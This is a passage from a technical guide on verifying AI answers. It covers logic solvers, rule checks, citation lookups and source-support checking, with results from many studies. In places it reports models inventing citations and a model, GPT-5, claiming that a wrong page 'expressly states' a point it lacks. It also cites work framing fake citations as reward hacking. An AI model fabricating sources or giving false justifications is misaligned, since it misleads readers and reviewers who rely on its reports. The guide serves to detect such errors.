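1. **Translation.** Several language models turn the exchange into logic: isFullTime = true, tenureMonths = 18, and the claim eligibleForParentalLeave = true.
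2. **Validation.** A solver, a program that works out which logical statements can be true together, tests the claim against the rules. Since 18 is more than 12, the claim follows, and the result is "valid".

The mathematical guarantee covers only validation. If the translation is right, the verdict correctly applies the policy's rules. AWS acknowledges that the translation may contain errors because language models produce it. The service therefore measures what share of the models produced equivalent translations, and the customer sets the minimum share. A high minimum makes verdicts more reliable but returns more answers as ambiguous. Even when all the models agree, the translation can be wrong, because they can all misread the text in the same way.

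The other verdicts are useful too. "Invalid" means that the claim contradicts the rules, and "satisfiable" means that it could be true or false depending on facts missing from the text. Sentence 3 of the sample answer would be "satisfiable" if the policy included the rule that an intruder who alters the running program makes it differ from the code loaded at launch. The solver would find one scenario in which the sentence is true, because nobody broke in, and another in which it is false. Two more rules could expose the conflict between sentences 4 and 5: that tampering with memory modules is a physical attack, and that a design promises no protection from attacks it excludes. Both examples depend on someone thinking of the rules in advance.

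Clark and Katz (2026) argue in *FOL-Proof* that such designs move the risk of error to the translation instead of removing it. Models drop or reverse a "not", confuse "all" with "some", leave out conditions and add clauses that aren't in the text. If the translator loses the "not" in "attestation does not prove that the code is safe", the solver will correctly check the opposite claim. Loose definitions also cause errors. AWS warns that if the policy describes tenureMonths only as how long somebody has worked, the models may not convert "two years" to 24.

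A "valid" result also covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. The service might approve the claim if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. The service does list the parts of the text it recognized but could not translate, and a careful customer would treat that list as a warning.

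AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, most of them at AWS, reports soundness above 99%, meaning that the method almost never confirmed a statement that did not follow from the policy. These figures measure agreement with a policy, so a valid answer can still be false if the handbook is wrong or the model that converted it made a mistake that nobody noticed.

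Researchers are trying to check the translation itself. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett) translates a statement into logic, back into ordinary language and into logic again, then uses a formal tool to compare the two logical versions. Clark and Katz object to round trips in general because an error can survive them. If the first translation loses a "not", the text translated back will lack it too, and the two logical versions will match.

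Their own check uses a hand-built English grammar, without a language model, to derive the possible meanings of a sentence. For instance, "Every student read a book" can mean that all the students read the same book, or that each read some book, possibly a different one. A solver then tests whether the translation matches any of these meanings. On logic benchmarks, the check was almost always right when it gave a verdict. It abstains when the grammar or the search is inconclusive, so it is less certain how much ordinary technical prose it can handle.

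### Weighing rules against their costs

A phrase or number rule takes almost no compute to run, and it gives an exact reason for each flag, which helps with repairs. When Handschuh and colleagues returned faulty drafts to a model with only the message "expected ';'", the model fixed 5 of 10 at the first request. With a message that named the fix, it repaired all 10. Rules are also repeatable, so their owner can run a changed rule on old answers and see exactly which verdicts differ.

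Rules work best when the relevant facts are in separate fields. Two tests from the same hackathon compared rules with a small 8-billion-parameter model. Of 300 synthetic invoices that an automated agent should have refused, code checks alone let 89 through and the model alone let 178 through. In a search for personal data in 300 synthetic documents, rules found 38.7% of the items and the model found 57.7%. A stronger model would probably change both comparisons. The difference between the tasks is still plausible, because an invoice has an amount and an account number to test, while personal details in running text take many forms.

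Over time, the main burden of a fixed rule is upkeep. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) acknowledges that the quality of results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy, and introduces tools for improving it. Attestation rules would need revision whenever AMD closes a side channel or researchers forge reports on another chip. Until someone revises it, an outdated rule keeps giving the same wrong verdict.

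A check also has to have consequences. Amazon's service returns findings but does not block anything, so the customer's software must act on them. Handschuh and colleagues call a check whose result changes nothing "decorative", and warn that it can look like evidence in a review.

Fixed rules are a sensible first filter for banned phrases, required fields, sums and quotations, but they are poor at determining whether a sentence is true. They can catch only the failures that somebody foresaw. None of the four attestation rules applies to the citations in sentences 2 and 6, and no list of suspicious words would reveal that Harwick and Osei never wrote the paper attributed to them. Detecting that requires a lookup in a catalog of real works.

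## Does the cited source exist?

An existence check searches catalogs of published work to find out whether a cited source is real and matches the citation. It is easier to automate than most checks because it needs only the reference, not the text of the source. The difficulty is interpreting an unsuccessful search.

### The lookup, step by step

A typical tool is CiteCheck, which Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues describe in *CITECHECK* (2026). It handles a scientific reference in four steps:

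1. **Parse the reference.** Fixed patterns split it into title, authors, year and any identifier, such as a DOI, a permanent code registered for a document. A language model takes over if the patterns fail.
2. **Search several databases.** The tool tries Crossref, where publishers register DOIs, then the academic indexes Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and finally a web search. Each covers works that the others lack.
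3. **Compare the fields.** The tool drops candidates whose titles are too different. A model then compares the citation with the best remaining record, including authors and year, and scores the match from 0 to 10.
4. **Decide.** A score of 7.25 or more means an exact match. A score from 1.25 up to 7.25 means a real work with a wrong detail, and anything lower means that no plausible match turned up.

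Title similarity usually depends on how many single-character edits turn one title into the other:

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer title

CiteVerifier, a tool that Xu, Qiu and colleagues built for *GHOSTCITE* (2026), compares only titles and counts them as a match if their similarity reaches 0.9. If a citation named *Launch Evidence for Rented Servers* and the database held a different paper, *Launch Evidence for Leased Servers*, the tool would match them, because only three of 34 characters differ and the similarity is 0.91. It can also reject a real paper, as when it flagged a reference that shortened "Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning" to "ANNs using CBR". Comparing authors, year and venue as well helps with both problems.

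A careful lookup needs four possible results:

| Result | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | One record agrees with the citation in every field | Go on to check what the source says |
| Wrong detail | Title and authors lead to one real work, but the year, venue or identifier is wrong | Correct the detail |
| Invented | The place where the work should be has a complete list, and the work is not on it | Remove the source and look for another |
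| Not found | No database returned a match | Flag the source and ask for a link or a copy |

Checking whether a source exists requires a rule for distinguishing wrong details from invented sources. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, counts a real work cited with the wrong year or venue as real. A real title paired with another work's authors counts as fabricated, because no work has that title and those authors.

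A program that checks whether a cited source exists has to open the record behind the DOI and compare it with the citation, because a working DOI can lead to a different paper. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental health and checked all 176 references by hand. The model had invented 35 of them. It gave DOIs for 33 of these, and 21 of the DOIs led to real but unrelated papers. A checker that tests only whether the link opens would pass all 21. A wrong DOI doesn't prove that a reference was invented either, since 51 of the 135 DOIs on real references were wrong.

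### "Not found" does not mean "invented"

A cited work may exist even if a database search doesn't find it. The database may not cover the work's publisher, language or document type, or the parser may have garbled the title.

Xu and colleagues measured how often this matters. They ran CiteVerifier on 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers at AI and computer security conferences, and it flagged 2,530. Sixteen research assistants then spent about a month searching for the flagged works by hand:

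- 1,301 references (51%) were valid.
- 490 (19%) pointed to websites, code and other non-academic sources.
- 739 (29%) were invalid. Of these, 603 were untraceable and 136 were real works with wrong details.

Fewer than three flags in ten therefore pointed to a bad reference. The same tool looked far better on references written by language models, about half of which were bad, and 392 of 400 sampled flags were right. Model output in tidy fields is easier to parse, but much of the difference comes from error rates, since precision falls as errors become rarer.

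A reference that can't be found can be called invented only after someone has looked where the citation says the work was published. One paper from 2022 cited "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" as part of a 2021 conference. Xu and colleagues checked the complete proceedings and found no such paper. Linardon and colleagues ended their searches by opening the cited journal issue and searching the publisher's site.

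Databases can also list works that don't exist. Xu and colleagues found a supposed 2018 article on hardware security that appears in Google Scholar only because other papers cite it. It isn't in the journal's archive. Authors may copy a fake reference from one another, so a match in the publisher's own record is stronger evidence that a work exists.

How a study counts citations that could not be assessed can change its headline error rate. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* covers 500 answers from five models to questions about orthodontics. Under a strict count, 74.2% of the answers contained at least one error. Counting every citation that could not be assessed as an error adds 78 answers and raises the figure to 89.8%.

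### Looking up court decisions

Case law has its own catalogs. The nonprofit Free Law Project runs CourtListener, a free database of court records. Its Citation Lookup page finds the case behind one citation at a time, and a version for programmers compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in the database and flags those it cannot find. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, sets out which mistakes this catches:

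| Mistake | What catches it |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Citation Lookup |
| The case is real but does not support the point | A careful reading of the case |
| A later court overturned the decision or set it aside | A citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a decision |
| The argument hurts the client, for instance by conceding too much | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

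Citation Lookup covers only the first row. A pass means that there is a case to read. A flagged case may still be real, because CourtListener's coverage of unreported state decisions is incomplete. Academic indexes cannot settle the matter because they do not cover US case law, and counting a miss there would make real court opinions look fabricated. Naboulsi therefore records a legal citation that CourtListener cannot match as "unverifiable", not "fabricated".

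Newer tools also try to check whether a cited source supports the text. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes an open-source program that extracts the citations from a filing, looks them up and makes this check. The team tested it on 26 filings known to contain false citations, and each took about eight minutes. The announcement gives no error rates.

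### How common invented sources are

In the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Since then, courts worldwide have issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI, according to a public database that the researcher Damien Charlotin maintains and Hicks cites. More than 800 involve licensed lawyers, and most of the others involve people representing themselves. The count includes only cases in which a court noticed the problem and wrote about it.

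In medicine, *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and colleagues, The Lancet, May 2026) audited about 2.5 million open-access papers from January 2023 to February 2026. A program checked each reference that had a PubMed identifier, a number from the main index of biomedical papers. It compared the reference with the record under that number, removed false alarms from the mismatches, and searched for the rest in four databases. The audit counted a reference as fabricated if none of the databases held it.

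CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes an audit that found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

The method's precision was 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 flagged references may be real works. Practical Neurology notes that the validation did not estimate the detection rate, so the number of fabricated references the method missed is unknown. The audit also skipped 23% of the 125.6 million references because they had no PubMed identifier, according to HealthDay's *audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026).

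That exclusion probably hid many invented references. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) asked three models for 300 references on neurocritical care with web search turned off. The models invented 85 of them, with rates from 8% for DeepSeek-V3 to 50% for Grok-4. Of the invented references, 54% had no identifier, compared with 26% of the others.

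A different method gives a much larger total. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from four large collections of papers. At first 4.9% had no match. Removing non-academic sources and repairing badly parsed titles reduced this to 1.54%, and a search of Google Scholar resolved some of the rest. Some references had failed to match even before language models were in wide use, so Zhao and colleagues treated that earlier share as a baseline of ordinary errors and counted only the excess as invented. They estimate that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025.

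Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were 8,140 fake references in PubMed Central, the archive the Lancet audit also used, in August 2025 alone, twice as many as the audit found in more than three years. The audit used strict criteria and covered only the open-access part of the archive. Zhao and colleagues call their estimate a likely lower bound because their matching is lenient, although anything besides fabrication that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate it. Their method also cannot identify which references are fake, so it cannot be used to check a particular text.

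Both studies found invented references spread across many papers, with few in each. In the Lancet audit, 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers had only one or two. Spot checks can therefore easily miss them. If one of a paper's 40 references is fake, a reader who checks five has a one-in-eight chance of finding it. Journals don't reliably find them either. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 preprints with unmatched references through to publication and estimate that 85% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

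Asking a model for sources can cause it to fabricate them. Naboulsi tested nine open models trained to act as assistants. An estimated 34% of their answers contained a fabricated source when the prompt did not ask for sources, compared with 74% when it asked for at least two citations. The models had 8 to 70 billion parameters, so the figures do not apply to the strongest commercial systems.

### Can a model tell whether a source is real?

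The simplest alternative to a lookup pipeline is to ask a model whether a reference is valid. Xu and colleagues tried this with 13 models released between December 2024 and September 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model judged 50 valid and 50 invalid references with web search on. Their average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Only Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 did better than a coin flip, with 56% accuracy, and it did so by flagging 94 of the 100 references. It caught all 50 invalid references but also flagged 44 of the 50 valid ones (88%). Its precision was 50/94, or about 53%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from a coin flip. Xu and colleagues list its "invalid precision" as 100%, but that figure is the detection rate.

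Newer models have done better, though on a different kind of test. Khajavi and colleagues collected 982 real physics references and left 356 unchanged. They had GPT-4o-mini corrupt details in 300 and rewrite the other 326 as papers that do not exist. They used 190 references to set CiteCheck's thresholds and the remaining 792 for the test. The table gives the F1 for each label and the average of the three:

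| Method | Exact match | Wrong detail | Invented or not found | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompt only | 55.6 | 45.8 | 63.9 | 55.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, web search | 75.0 | 70.1 | 90.0 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4, prompt only | 56.1 | 52.1 | 79.8 | 62.7 |
| GPT-5.4, web search | 73.0 | 61.8 | 83.9 | 73.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompt only | 65.7 | 58.2 | 82.1 | 68.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, web search | 77.5 | 74.3 | 91.6 | 81.2 |
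| Claude Sonnet 4.6, web search and 27 worked examples | 77.8 | 76.6 | 94.3 | 82.9 |
| CiteCheck | 86.1 | 81.7 | 98.3 | 88.7 |

Web search helped every model. CiteCheck used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare the records, so its lead over the same model with search probably comes mostly from the ordered lookup and the tuned thresholds. The label for wrong details was the hardest for every method, because a small difference may be an error or another way of writing the same reference.

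The score of 98.3 for inventions should be read with more caution. Khajavi and colleagues built the test from works they knew to be retrievable, and 85% of them were on arXiv, a free preprint server that the tool can search directly. The test therefore contained few, if any, real works that the databases lack. In CiteVerifier's case, half of the flags were valid references that the lookup could not match. CiteCheck also puts "invented" and "not found" under one label, so a user cannot tell which one a flag means.

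Agreement between models is another sign that a citation is real, and checking it needs no database. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), a study of 69,557 citations from ten models, citations on which at least three models agreed were accurate 95.6% of the time. This works as a quick filter, but it would probably reject many real, little-known papers, since the titles that recur are mostly famous ones.

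### A lookup with a second judge

Naboulsi's pre-registered experiment is a harder test of a lookup than CiteCheck's because it used citations that models had written in their answers. The pipeline extracted 40,840 citations and looked them up in academic and legal databases. In an early check on 50 citations, the lookup alone agreed with Naboulsi's blind labels on only 46%. It could not distinguish a work that does not exist from one that its databases did not cover. A missing database makes this worse, and Semantic Scholar was unavailable during the main run.

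Naboulsi therefore added a judge, a language model that could search the web and open pages. It rechecked every citation that the lookup had labeled fabricated or unverifiable. If the judge reached a verdict, that verdict replaced the lookup's label. Otherwise, the label stood.

With the judge, agreement on the 50 citations rose to 96%, but 44 of them were real, so always answering "real" would have scored 88%. A second check used 150 citations with more fabrications. After weighting, the pipeline was right on 71.9%, compared with 54.6% for always answering "real". It caught 57 of the 73 fabrications.

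When the judge overruled the lookup and labelled a citation real, it was correct in 43 of 45 cases. Its "fabricated" verdicts were correct in 48 of 60 cases. Accuracy was lowest for the lookup's own "real" verdicts, which the pipeline accepted without the judge's review. Only 12 of 20 were correct.

The lookup made mistakes in both directions, but the judge could correct only one kind. Naboulsi had validated the shortcut on earlier data. If most citations there were real, as in the first check, a "real" verdict would usually have been right even if the lookup was poor at detecting fabrications. The main run had far more fabrications, so the lookup could wrongly accept more of them. Naboulsi then had the judge review 6,852 of the accepted citations. For prompts that asked for sources, this raised the estimated share of answers with a fabrication from 57% to the 74% given above. The samples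 are small and one person assigned all the labels, but the size of the increase suggests that a pipeline should at least review a sample of the citations it accepts.

The verdicts of a judge that searches the web can also shift during a run. One such judge labelled 37% of the first 16,500 citations as fabricated, then 49% of the next 7,500, and the share stayed at that level. The mix of citations had barely changed, and Naboulsi could not establish the cause. Publishers' sites also sometimes blocked access, so some real papers were labelled "unverifiable". Anyone who runs such a judge could periodically retest it on a fixed set of known references to detect shifts in its verdicts.

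### The lookup on the sample answer

Sentence 2 of the sample answer cites *Launch Evidence for Rented Servers* by Harwick and Osei, 2024. Parsing the citation yields a title, two surnames and a year, but no venue or identifier. Searching for the title and then for the authors finds no matching work, so the correct result is "not found". The paper is invented, but the lookup cannot establish that because the citation names no journal or conference whose contents someone could inspect.

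For a high-risk claim, "not found" should still produce a flag. The flag should say that the source is missing and the claim is unchecked, because a claim can be true even if its cited source does not exist, as in sentence 2. Topaz told CBS News that this happens when an author states a fact and asks an AI tool for a citation, and the tool supplies one that does not exist. Without a search tool, the same model may invent another source when asked for a replacement, so any new citation has to go through the lookup as well.

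Sentence 6 cites the primer *AMD SEV-SNP*, but the lookup returns two candidates because AMD's 2020 white paper has the same main title. The sentence gives no author or year, so only the word "primer" points to the right one. The sentence passes whichever document the program picks, because both exist, even though it claims the opposite of what the primer says.

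## Does the cited source say what the claim says?

A support check compares a claim with the text of its cited source, so it can start only after a lookup has found the right document. It also requires judging meaning, which a fixed rule cannot do.

Citations in language-model answers often appear not to support the claims they are attached to. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, sent 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange forums to ten language models with web search, then compared 761,495 citations in the answers with the cited pages. For 30.6% of the citations, the page gave only tangential evidence or none. The rate ranged from 12.3% to 44.9% across models. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, made all these comparisons, so the figures depend on its accuracy.

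### Two ways to judge support

The cheaper method uses an entailment model, a small model that reads a passage and a claim and returns three probabilities that add up to 1: the passage supports the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. Dixit and Pandey (2026), in *R2VC*, use one in a fact-checker that searches Wikipedia for evidence. It scores the claim against up to 16 passages and keeps the highest support score and the highest contradiction score. It then applies a cut-off of 0.60 to each and a margin of 0.10. Dixit and Pandey do not spell out how the margin enters, but the natural rule is:

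- "true" if support is at least 0.60 and beats contradiction by at least 0.10;
- "false" if contradiction is at least 0.60 and beats support by at least 0.10;
- "uncertain" otherwise.

For example, the claim might be "Adults may take four tablets of drug X a day" (the scores here are invented). A passage on adult doses scores 0.72 for support, and another that limits adults with kidney disease to two tablets scores 0.66 for contradiction. Both scores clear the cut-off, but they differ by only 0.06, so the result is "uncertain". If the search had missed the second passage, the result would have been "true".

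Keeping only the highest score also creates many chances for error. If each irrelevant passage independently has a 2% chance of getting a falsely high support score, there is a 28% chance that at least one of 16 will get one (1 − 0.98¹⁶).

The other method gives a language model the source, the claim and a written rubric. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tell the model to check the source for the claim's specific facts, numbers and dates, and for contradictions. The model scores the claim 1 if the source supports it and 0 if the facts are contradicted, missing or impossible to verify, and gives a short reason. In their example, a claim that the Taylor series is a finite sum should score 0 because the cited textbook defines it as an infinite one.

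### Three sources of error

A checker may read the wrong part of a long source. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* that reading only the beginning of a passage makes several times as many citations look unsupported. Their checker moves a 600-character window along the text in steps of 300 characters and accepts the claim if any window supports it. A window can still separate a rule from its exception. Choosing the passage that shares the most words with the claim does not solve this, because contradicting passages use similar vocabulary. In one set of scientific claims, word overlap was 6.4% for supporting passages and 5.5% for contradicting ones.

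The passage may also come from the wrong document. Dixit and Pandey sorted 250 of R2VC's errors by hand, and the largest group was failed searches, in which the system had usually fetched a page about something else with a similar name. R2VC's confidence was also highest on these errors. A checker that starts from a precise citation avoids much of this problem, but it can still fetch the wrong document when two share a title.

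A source may support only part of a claim. In *GANDR*, a system for legal answers, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example "Either party may terminate for material breach", where the cited clause mentions breach but does not specify "either party". GANDR has a separate verdict for partial support. Leung and colleagues used a yes-or-no rubric, but some of the models they used returned 0.5 anyway. Their scoring counts 0.5 as a pass, which would be a poor choice for checking a claim about a dose.

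Some claims rest on two sources. "This server's firmware is recent enough to block the attack" needs the server's attestation report, which gives the installed version, and a notice from AMD, which gives the version that fixed the flaw. Neither document supports the claim alone, so a checker that scores them separately raises a false alarm. *VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a method for writing answers with citations, joins all the passages that a statement cites and tests them together. This prevents the false alarm but can miss a useless citation, because the joined text passes even if only one passage supports the statement.

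### Does a better checker cost more?

Leung and colleagues compared eight language models as citation checkers. They took one long report on 25 topics, including beekeeping and black holes, and planted errors such as wrong dates, reversed causes and exaggerations in about 60% of its claims. The report yielded 624 pairs of claim and citation. Each pair needed one label for whether the source was relevant and another for whether it supported the claim.

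Six models proposed the 1,248 labels, and a human reviewer checked them all. All six models agreed on 870, and the reviewer settled the other 378. In the final labels, 79.3% of the sources were relevant but only 18.4% supported their claim.

In the table, cost is relative to the cheapest model. F1 measures how well each model recognized good citations, not errors.

| Model | Cost | Relevance: F1 (kappa) | Support: F1 (kappa) |
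|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.851 (0.523) | 0.649 (0.590) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.823 (0.461) | 0.724 (0.653) |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.908 (0.636) | 0.710 (0.649) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.888 (0.542) | 0.671 (0.580) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.746 (0.343) | 0.708 (0.632) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.819 (0.463) | 0.670 (0.615) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.700 (0.322) | 0.726 (0.675) |
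| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.866 (0.551) | 0.750 (0.701) |

A model's price did not predict its accuracy. The confidence intervals for all eight models' support scores overlap, so the test cannot rank the models on support. The two models with the top scores, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, had also helped propose the labels, which may have favored them. On the 378 disputed labels, GPT-5.4-mini replaced Opus as the top scorer on support.

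The checkers rarely accepted planted errors, rejecting about 86% of the subtlest edits and nearly all of the negations. Their main fault was rejecting good citations. When they judged support, their false-alarm rates ranged from 18% for GPT-5.4-mini to 47% for GPT-OSS-120B.

The wide spread on relevance comes partly from the rubric, which covered both whether the page was on the same topic and whether it provided "supporting information for the claims". The calculus textbook meets only the first criterion. Models that gave more weight to the second marked on-topic pages as irrelevant, and all eight models marked fewer pages as relevant than the final labels did. A checker for high-risk text can drop the relevance question, because any source that supports a claim is relevant to it.

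### The right case but the wrong page

Law offers a harder test, because lawyers often cite an exact page. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs, left the claims alone and changed what they cited. Fourteen set-ups of 13 models then judged whether each citation supported its claim:

| Change to the citation | Detection rate, court opinions | Detection rate, briefs |
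|---|---|---|
| A case from an unrelated document | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Another case cited in the same document | 74–93% | Not tested |
| Another page of the same case | 37–61% | 52–83% |

The models mostly recognized the topic and treated that as support. In one example, a claim quotes a court as holding that "statements must be analyzed in context", but the substituted page describes competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and attributed to the page a sentence that is not there. It gave a similar reason, such as that the page "expressly states" the point, for about two-thirds of the wrong pages it accepted. A reader who checks only the model's explanation would probably be convinced.

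These results look much worse than those of Leung and colleagues, but the planted errors differ. Changing a date in a claim usually makes the source contradict it, and the model can find the conflict. A wrong page from the right case often contains nothing that conflicts with the claim, so the model has to detect that the supporting text is missing.

Verma then wrote a stricter prompt that told the models to look for quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on the right topic. On court opinions, the detection rate for wrong pages rose by 10 to 28 percentage points, but the false-alarm rate also rose by 1 to 25 points. GPT-4.1's detection rate rose from 38% to 66%, and its false-alarm rate from 11% to 23%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest false-alarm rate, at 5% with the new prompt, but still missed almost half of the wrong pages.

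A fixed rule could catch some of the wrong pages that GPT-5 missed. In the missed cases where the claim included a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time. An exact-quotation search would flag those cases without a model.

Some of the altered citations may still support their claims by chance, which would make the models look worse than they are. Legal analysts who judged a small sample agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time.

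### Why two studies of agreement differ so much

GANDR uses one model call to draft a legal answer and a separate one to check each claim against its cited passage. The checker returns one of four verdicts: supported, partial, unsupported or miscited. Two law-trained annotators labeled 148 claims without seeing the checker's verdicts. They agreed on 131 claims (kappa 0.846), and the checker gave the same verdict as they did on 45.8% of those (kappa 0.275).

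The tool did better when its last three verdicts were merged into a single flag, with a precision of 0.80 and a detection rate of 0.88. But these figures depend on the sample. Qian, Wang and colleagues drew 37 claims from each verdict, so the tool had already flagged three-quarters of them. The published rates correspond to 96 flags, of which 77 were right, and 35 passes, of which 11 were wrong. The tool therefore flagged 44% of the sound claims (19 of 43), and annotators rejected nearly a third of its "supported" verdicts. If the tool passed 80% of claims in ordinary use, and its flags and passes were wrong as often as in this sample, it would detect only about 39% of the bad claims. This estimate is rough because the sample has only 35 passes.

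Even the 0.88 is an upper bound, because the annotators labeled only the claims the tool had extracted. Suppose an answer says, "The contract allows termination for breach and forbids assignment", and the splitter drops the second half. The tool then gives no verdict on assignment, and the annotators can't mark it as missing. To find such errors, someone has to compare the list of claims with the original answer.

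Acting on these verdicts automatically made the answers worse. In normal use, GANDR attaches them to the answer for the reader and does not block anything. When the team instead required the checker to verify 95% of an answer's claims, with up to three rounds of drafting, 92.7% of runs still failed. The share of answers that were correct and had traceable citations fell from 70.8% to 48.1%.

Seo and colleagues report far better agreement. On 200 samples per task, GPT-4o-mini's kappa with the majority of three annotators was between 0.79 and 0.88 across five tasks. Four of these tasks were about sorting questions and sources into types, such as telling a news site from a company page. The fifth was a support check on a five-level scale:

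| Score | Label | Relation to the source |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Supported | The source backs every claim |
| 4 | Amplified | The sentence omits a critical qualifier |
| 3 | Contradicted | The sentence reverses a claim or removes its hedge |
| 2 | Misattributed | The source gives only tangential evidence |
| 1 | Fabricated | The source supports none of it |

The kappa for this task was 0.858, but 140 of the 200 samples were clear cases, 100 "supported" and 40 "fabricated". GANDR's sample had equal shares of all four verdicts, and its claims cited passages that a search had picked as relevant to the question, so its checker had to make fine distinctions between on-topic passages much more often. The two studies also used different models, so the gap in kappa can't be attributed to the difficulty of law alone.

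The 30.6% failure rate counts only scores of 1 and 2. A sentence that reverses its source scores 3, and one that drops a critical qualifier scores 4, so neither counts as a failure. A checker for high-risk claims should flag both.

### Should the writer check its own citations?

Using one model to write and to check makes a system simpler. Qian, Fan and colleagues tested this in VeriCite, which drafts an answer, discards statements that the cited passages do not support, and rewrites the rest. The small model Llama 3 8B wrote answers to 200 questions, and three different checkers filtered its statements:

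| Checker | Citation F1 | Answer correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 80.1 | 36.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, the writer itself | 73.0 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model | 79.2 | 37.0 |

The entailment model beat the writer by seven points on citations and matched DeepSeek-R1 at a much lower cost. The writer may have done worse because it repeated its own misreadings, or because an 8-billion-parameter model is a weak checker of any text. The test does not show which, but trying a second small language model as the checker would have. The citation score may also favor the entailment model, because the score follows a benchmark that uses entailment to decide whether a passage supports a statement.

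### Setting a limit on missed errors

Goo and colleagues start from the assumption that every checker is unreliable. They ran five on the same cited answers about scientific papers, and the share of unsupported citations came out anywhere from about 3% to about 18%. A test on 208 scientific claims with human labels shows why:

| Checker | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore, a small model trained to judge citations | 54% | 10% |
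| The checker from OpenScholar, a research assistant | 92% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 54% |
| RAGAS, a toolkit for testing search-based answers | 96% | 70% |
| DeBERTa, an entailment model | 97% | 75% |

Much of the 18% therefore consists of good citations that a strict checker rejected. The checkers' results differ mainly because some are stricter than others. Three of the five give numerical scores, and these three ranked good citations above bad ones about equally well, with areas under the curve from 0.87 to 0.90.

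Instead of looking for a better checker, Goo and colleagues choose the threshold so that it catches a set share of unsupported citations:

1. Collect unsupported citations that people have labeled, and have the checker score each for support.
2. Sort the *n* scores from lowest to highest.
3. For a target detection rate *t*, compute *k* = (*n* + 1) × *t*, rounded up.
4. Use the *k*-th score as the threshold, and flag every new citation that scores at or below it.

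With 19 labeled errors and a target of 90%, *k* is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If new errors resemble the labeled ones, the next error's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions around the 19 known scores. The rule flags the error in 18 of those positions, so it catches at least 90% of errors on average. This guarantee holds even if the checker is poor, but a poor checker will flag more good citations.

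The guarantee holds only for errors that resemble those used to set the threshold. Goo and colleagues first set the threshold on easy errors, in which the cited passage came from elsewhere in the same paper. The rule then caught 90% of new errors of that kind and flagged only 3% of citations from OpenScholar and 6% from PaperQA2, a similar system. But it caught only 37% of 71 harder errors, in which the passage was on topic and contradicted the claim. When they set the threshold on the harder errors instead, the rule again caught 90%, but it flagged about 46% of the systems' citations.

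They recommend labeling at least 200 flagged citations from the system that will use the checker. A random sample of all the system's citations would be safer, because labeling only flagged ones would leave out errors that the checker scores too highly to flag.

### The check on sentence 6

Sentence 6 of the sample answer cites the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* for the claim that attestation shows that code behaves as its vendor says. The checker first needs the right document. If it opens AMD's white paper of the same name instead, it may find nothing on the point and correctly flag the claim as "unsupported", but with the wrong explanation.

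As with the exact-quotation rule, the verdict depends on whether the checker reads the primer's item on vendors' claims together with its heading, which marks the list as things that attestation does not prove. In this table, the scores are invented and the verdicts follow the R2VC thresholds:

| Text that the checker reads | Support | Contradiction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item alone | 0.75 | 0.05 | True, so the sentence passes |
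| The heading and the item together | 0.03 | 0.90 | False, so the checker flags it |
| Both, as separate passages | 0.75 | 0.90 | False, by a margin of 0.15 |

A language model that reads the whole page should easily catch the explicit contradiction. A checker that works with short passages should attach the heading to every list item. The flag should also quote the heading, so that an editor knows to reverse the sentence instead of looking for another source.

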